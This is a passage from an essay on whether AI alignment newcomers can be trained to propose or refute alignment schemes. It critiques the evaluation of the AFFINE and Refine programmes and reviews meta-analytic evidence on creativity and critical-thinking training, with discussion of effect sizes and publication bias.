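| Effect on their understanding of the alignment problem | 8.6 |
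| Long-term effect on productivity | 8.0 |
| Long-term effect on mental state | 8.1 |

A month later, participants were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. AFFINE also published testimonials, including one from a participant who thought the seminar was extremely well designed for coming up with interesting new ideas.

These reports show fairly clearly that participants valued the month, but they are poor evidence of how good the participants' ideas were. In the laboratory studies, people couldn't predict the originality of their own ideas, and Rietzschel's students were satisfied with choices no better than chance. The seminar participants also had to judge its long-term effects only a month after it ended.

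The organisers' reason for avoiding output measures is still good. Participants who know their proposals will be counted may write several safe ones instead of working on a difficult one. But this is a problem with using a measure as a target during the programme. The organisers could have set a short task at the beginning and end, kept the results from mentors and funders, and used them only to compare the group's average before and after.

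For future seminars, AFFINE plans to start with the hard problems and the obvious inadequacies of existing models, and to add workshops on skills such as builder-breaker. This is close to what Shimi recommended after Refine. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two programmes weren't independent. Linda Linsefors participated in Refine and mentored at AFFINE. Demski also mentored at AFFINE, and his essay on the builder-breaker game had been circulating for years.

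AFFINE's funding request, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, also proposed a year-long fellowship for about ten of the most promising participants if AFFINE could raise the money. The retrospective still lists a longer fellowship among AFFINE's plans, along with another seminar as early as the end of 2026.

### Nobody tested the skills before and after

None of these programmes has published a test of how well its participants could propose or refute schemes before and after training. When a commenter asked Shimi about statistics for programmes meant to produce conceptual researchers, he knew of none, though he guessed the MATS organisers might have some. Refine had arranged for five established researchers to look at participants' work at the end. Their judgement could show whether the work was exciting, but it couldn't show improvement without a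 similar judgement at the start.

Wentworth's second group came closest to a before-and-after test, though by accident, because it played the Game Tree in the first week and again in the fifth. Someone could count the valid counterexamples in the documents from each round. But before the second round, Wentworth asked participants to look at Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and at essays on why popular strategies fail, so a better score could mean only that they remembered the objections they had just read. The comparison would be more informative if both rounds used unfamiliar proposals whose flaws weren't in the reading.

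The reports of deeper understanding and better criticism are therefore impressions. They may well be right, but a newcomer could learn the standard objections in three months and still be unable to find new ones or devise a proposal that withstands them.

Refine's result is equally weak evidence that people can't learn to produce new agendas. Shimi gave his score only a few weeks after the programme ended, and he still expected most participants to contribute to the field eventually. Wentworth wanted a year for training, and MATS reports that Connectors often take a long time to produce useful work.

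A longer follow-up of the same five people wouldn't settle it either, because we can't know what they would have done without Refine. Suppose 2% of comparable people develop a new agenda by themselves and a good programme raises this to 10%. An experiment would need roughly 140 people with training and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Refine and AFFINE took far fewer people, so programmes of their size could more realistically measure smaller steps, such as how many new counterexamples a participant finds in an afternoon.

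## Which of the two skills improves in controlled training studies?

Refine and AFFINE had no untrained group to compare their participants with. Psychologists and education researchers have run hundreds of controlled studies of courses in creativity and critical thinking, which are roughly general versions of producing and evaluating proposals. Most participants in these studies were school pupils or university students, and their tasks were much simpler than designing an AI training scheme or looking for flaws in one.

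### Putting different tests on one scale

Reviewers who combine these studies need a common scale, because each study may use a different test. They usually convert the results to a standardised effect size, g:

g = (average score with training − average score without it) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If trained students average 53 points, untrained students average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, a trained student would outscore an untrained one in about 58% of random pairings, compared with 50% if the training did nothing. A gain of this size could be worthwhile across a whole school but would be hard to notice in one person.

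### Courses in having ideas

Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training*, combined 70 studies with 4,210 participants and found that training had an average effect size of 0.68. Many of the courses taught explicit strategies. In one early experiment, people used a checklist of possible changes, such as altering the shape or rearranging the parts, to think of ways to improve a door knob. They came up with more ideas than untrained people did.

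The average effect was 0.84 for solving new problems and 0.75 for divergent thinking, but only 0.35 for making something creative, which is probably the closest of the three to writing a proposal. Smaller studies had an average effect of 1.00 and larger ones 0.35, although the number of participants in a study shouldn't change how well a course works.

Publication bias could explain much of that difference. Suppose a course has a true effect of 0.3, and many researchers each test it on 53 people. Their results would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.275, so a result would need to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant. Only about one study in five would reach that threshold, and the average effect in those studies would be 0.69. If journals published only those studies, readers would think the course was more than twice as effective as it is. Larger studies are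 less affected because they can detect an effect of 0.3 without overestimating it.

*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) tested for this bias in 169 studies from 1970 to 2022. All the studies had a control group, and 48 were unpublished. The average effect was 0.53 before any correction. *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults* (Haase, Hanel and Gronau) found the same average in a collection of studies that also covered meditation and drugs.

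The average effect was 0.58 in published studies and 0.38 in unpublished ones, even though the two groups were similar in size and design. Smaller studies had significantly larger effects only among the published ones. We would expect this if researchers or journals had held back disappointing results.

Sio and Lortie-Forgues corrected the average in several ways. One method added 52 hypothetical missing studies, all with negative effects, so that the results of small studies were no longer skewed towards good outcomes. Another used only the most precise tenth of the studies. These two methods and two others gave estimates between 0.29 and 0.32. A further calculation gave 0.14, which wasn't significantly different from zero, but the researchers gave it less weight because it tends to underestimate effects when results vary as much as these do.

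| Creativity studies | Effect size | Chance that a trained person beats an untrained one |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, all studies | 0.68 | 68% |
| Sio and Lortie-Forgues, before correction | 0.53 | 65% |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.29 to 0.32 | 58–59% |
| The 19 best-designed studies, before correction | 0.28 | 58% |
| The same 19 studies, after correction | 0.09 to 0.13 | 53–54% |

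Weak designs may have inflated the results too. In 44% of the studies, researchers assigned existing groups, such as whole school classes, to the training or control condition, so the effect of a better teacher could be mistaken for an effect of the training. Only 35% gave the control group other training. In the rest, people in the trained group may have done better partly because they expected to. The 19 best studies met three of four criteria, and no study met all four. The criteria were random assignment of individuals, an alternative course for the control group, a test before training, and enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3.

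Creativity courses probably help people produce ideas, but the average benefit could be very small. The effects varied widely, so individual courses may be much better or worse than average. Two thirds of the studies measured only divergent thinking, which is weak evidence of whether a trained person could produce a proposal that works.

Scott and colleagues also found that courses had larger effects when they emphasised identifying the problem or critical thinking, and smaller effects when they relied on imagery or expressive activities. This fits Christiano's way of repairing schemes. But once the researchers accounted for the other steps a course taught, more emphasis on evaluating ideas went with slightly smaller gains. Some of these patterns are probably due to chance, because the analysis compared so many features across only 70 studies.

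### Courses in critical thinking

Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) did the equivalent review for critical thinking. They kept 341 results from studies with control groups and standardised tests, and found an average effect size of 0.30. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a summary of the review for teachers, reports that the effect was similar across age groups, subjects and course lengths. Even courses lasting between an hour and two days had a significant effect.

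People taking the standardised tests mostly judge inferences and arguments supplied to them, so the tests measure checking much more than refuting.

The average effect was larger, at 0.57, when the test used material from the course's own subject. Part of the difference came from tests that teachers or researchers had written. On standardised tests of critical thinking within a subject, the effect was 0.40. Courses that combined realistic problems, discussion and individual mentoring also averaged 0.57 on the general tests, although that average comes from only 19 results. An alignment course might therefore do better to have people discuss real proposals with an experienced critic than to give them general lessons on fallacies.

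Control groups matter because people can improve between two tests by getting older, taking other courses or remembering the first test. Clearing House Unterricht compared research designs and found an average effect of 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after a course, and 0.30 in experiments with random assignment.

The same problem affects estimates of how much students learn at university. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking* (Huber and Kuncel, 2015) concluded that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college experience. But few students are assigned to college at random, and Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that an uncontrolled gain combines the effect of college with everything else that differs between the groups. Van Damme, writing for the OECD, similarly says that its analysis can't confirm that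 university teaching caused the gain.

For anyone designing a course, Huber and Kuncel's more useful finding is that efforts to build critical thinking into a whole curriculum didn't necessarily lead to larger long-term gains than an ordinary degree. This is consistent with Abrami's result, because a course can give students an early advantage before their classmates catch up. A test in the last week of a course could therefore overstate the course's lasting value.

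### An instruction that reduces bias

Sometimes people check arguments badly because they don't want the conclusion to be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty reports of research on whether it deters murder. People in such experiments usually find more fault with research that contradicts their views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to stop this. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result worked better. In a second experiment, considering the opposite also made people less one-sided when they tested a belief about someone's personality.

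The first experiment tested checking, because participants had the reports in front of them. The second was a little closer to refuting, because participants had to look for information that might count against a belief. Neither showed that people would keep using the strategy after the experimenter stopped reminding them, so the experiments are better evidence that the instruction is useful than that participants learned a skill.

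The instruction to consider the opposite could still help builders with the bias Trouche and colleagues found, in which people favour their own arguments. Someone who proposes a regulariser for ELK could ask whether the argument for it would seem convincing if a rival had proposed it. But this only helps if the builder can see the flaw, and considering the opposite doesn't tell anyone how to construct the random-seed reporter.

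### Forecasts that people can score

Evaluating is harder to test, because there is often no right answer to compare a judgement with. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events that will soon either happen or not. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a training module in four years of world politics tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and taught principles such as starting a forecast from how often similar events have happened.

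The researchers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters who took the training had scores 6 to 11% better than those who didn't. If an untrained group averaged 0.20, a 10% improvement would bring the average down to 0.18.

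These percentages aren't comparable with the effect sizes from the other studies, because they don't account for how much forecasters differed from each other. But the result is unusually convincing because the questions weren't exercises from the course, and nobody knew the answers when the forecasters made their predictions.

Someone judging an ELK entry could apply the same principle by starting from the overall success rate, since about one entry in six won a prize, and then adjusting for the entry's merits. That might prevent overconfidence about a clever scheme. It would help less with choosing which of several clever schemes deserves a year of work, and forecasting practice doesn't directly teach anyone to judge novelty.

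### The missing evidence on refuting

Abrami's review doesn't report finding counterexamples as a separate outcome, and the creativity reviews are about producing ideas. So there is much less controlled evidence on teaching people to find counterexamples than on teaching the other skills.

The nearest example in Clearing House Unterricht is Kaberman and Dori's experiment with more than 900 final-year chemistry pupils. All took the same computer-based lessons, and some also learned a system for classifying questions and practised using it to write their own. At the end, pupils read about topics such as a chocolate diet and had to come up with critical questions about the information. The training had very large effects.

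This is closer to refuting than a multiple-choice test is, because the pupils had to produce the criticism themselves. But they could ask a good question without finding a counterexample. A pupil might ask whether the dieters also ate less of everything else, without showing that they did. The final test also measured almost exactly what the extra training had taught.

The clearest improvement in refutation itself is still the one Deng and colleagues got by training an AI model to break faulty programs. We can't infer from it how much or how quickly a person would improve.

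### Is the comparison fair?

The reviews report a larger effect for producing ideas (0.53) than for critical thinking (0.30), but the two are tied once Sio and Lortie-Forgues correct their estimate for publication bias. Neither comparison is quite fair. Abrami's team checked for publication bias and found no obvious signs of it, but they didn't use the newer corrections. If those corrections reduced the critical-thinking estimate by the same proportion as the creativity estimate, it would fall from 0.30 to about 0.17. But Abrami's team had already removed the weaker tests, so the right reduction might be much smaller.

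Noisy tests also make training look less effective. If R is a test's reliability, then

observed effect = true effect × √R.

If training had a true effect of 0.40 on both building and refuting, a refuting test with a reliability of 0.90 would show an effect of 0.38, while a building test with a reliability of 0.50 would show only 0.28. Refuting would look easier to teach, even though people had improved equally at both.

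The choice of participants can have a similar effect. If a course adds three points to everyone's score, g is 0.3 in a group with a standard deviation of 10, but 0.5 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 6. A course for selected alignment researchers could therefore appear more effective than the same course for a mixed group of volunteers.

Scott and colleagues found no sign that creativity courses do better by teaching to the test. The average effect was 0.63 in studies whose exercises resembled the final test and 0.72 in the others. Sio and Lortie-Forgues found no significant difference either, although they warn that publication bias and poor-quality studies could hide one.

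It is less certain whether the skill transfers to other tasks and how long it lasts. In Scott's review, studies that used a separate task to test transfer had an average effect of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the rest. In one experiment, students practised inventing words and descriptions that suggested other things, as training for writing poems. Their poems became more creative, but their stories did not. In another, students still did better on unfamiliar problems six months after a course in problem solving. Only 23 of the 169 studies in the later review included a delayed test, so nobody knows how typical such lasting gains are.

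Transfer matters more in alignment than in most school subjects because the next important proposal may fail for a reason that no standard counterexample covers. Builders have the same problem when their repairs answer only familiar objections.

### Does faster feedback make refuting easier to practise?

People may improve faster at refuting than at building because they get feedback sooner and more often. A student who suggests n = 40 as a counterexample to a claim about primes can check it in seconds. Someone who proposes a training scheme may wait months to learn whether it works, or never find out. If trying a refutation takes half an hour and developing a scheme takes ten hours, then 30 hours of practice gives someone 60 chances to learn from a mistake in refuting, but only three in building.

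Deng's experiment suggests that fast feedback alone isn't enough. Its two rewards arrived equally quickly, but only the reward for inputs that broke programs helped much, probably because it gave the model more information about what it had done right.

The forecasting results are more ambiguous. Practice contributed to accuracy separately from the training, as we would expect if people learned from seeing how their predictions turned out. But the forecasters chose how many questions to answer, and keener people may have practised more and been more accurate anyway. The benefit of the training module doesn't depend much on feedback, since forecasters learned its principles in under an hour.

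Course length made no significant difference in Abrami's review. Longer creativity courses had slightly larger effects, but this relationship disappeared once Sio and Lortie-Forgues accounted for other features of the studies. Length should also matter if people improve mainly through repeated correction. Many courses may instead work by giving people a strategy they can use straight away, such as a checklist or the instruction to consider the opposite. People could then gain quickly from a short course and still need years of practice to become really good.

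Breakers also can't always find out quickly whether an objection is right. Software can't test a counterexample to an ELK scheme, so two beginners practising together could exchange objections every few minutes and still teach each other to accept bad ones.
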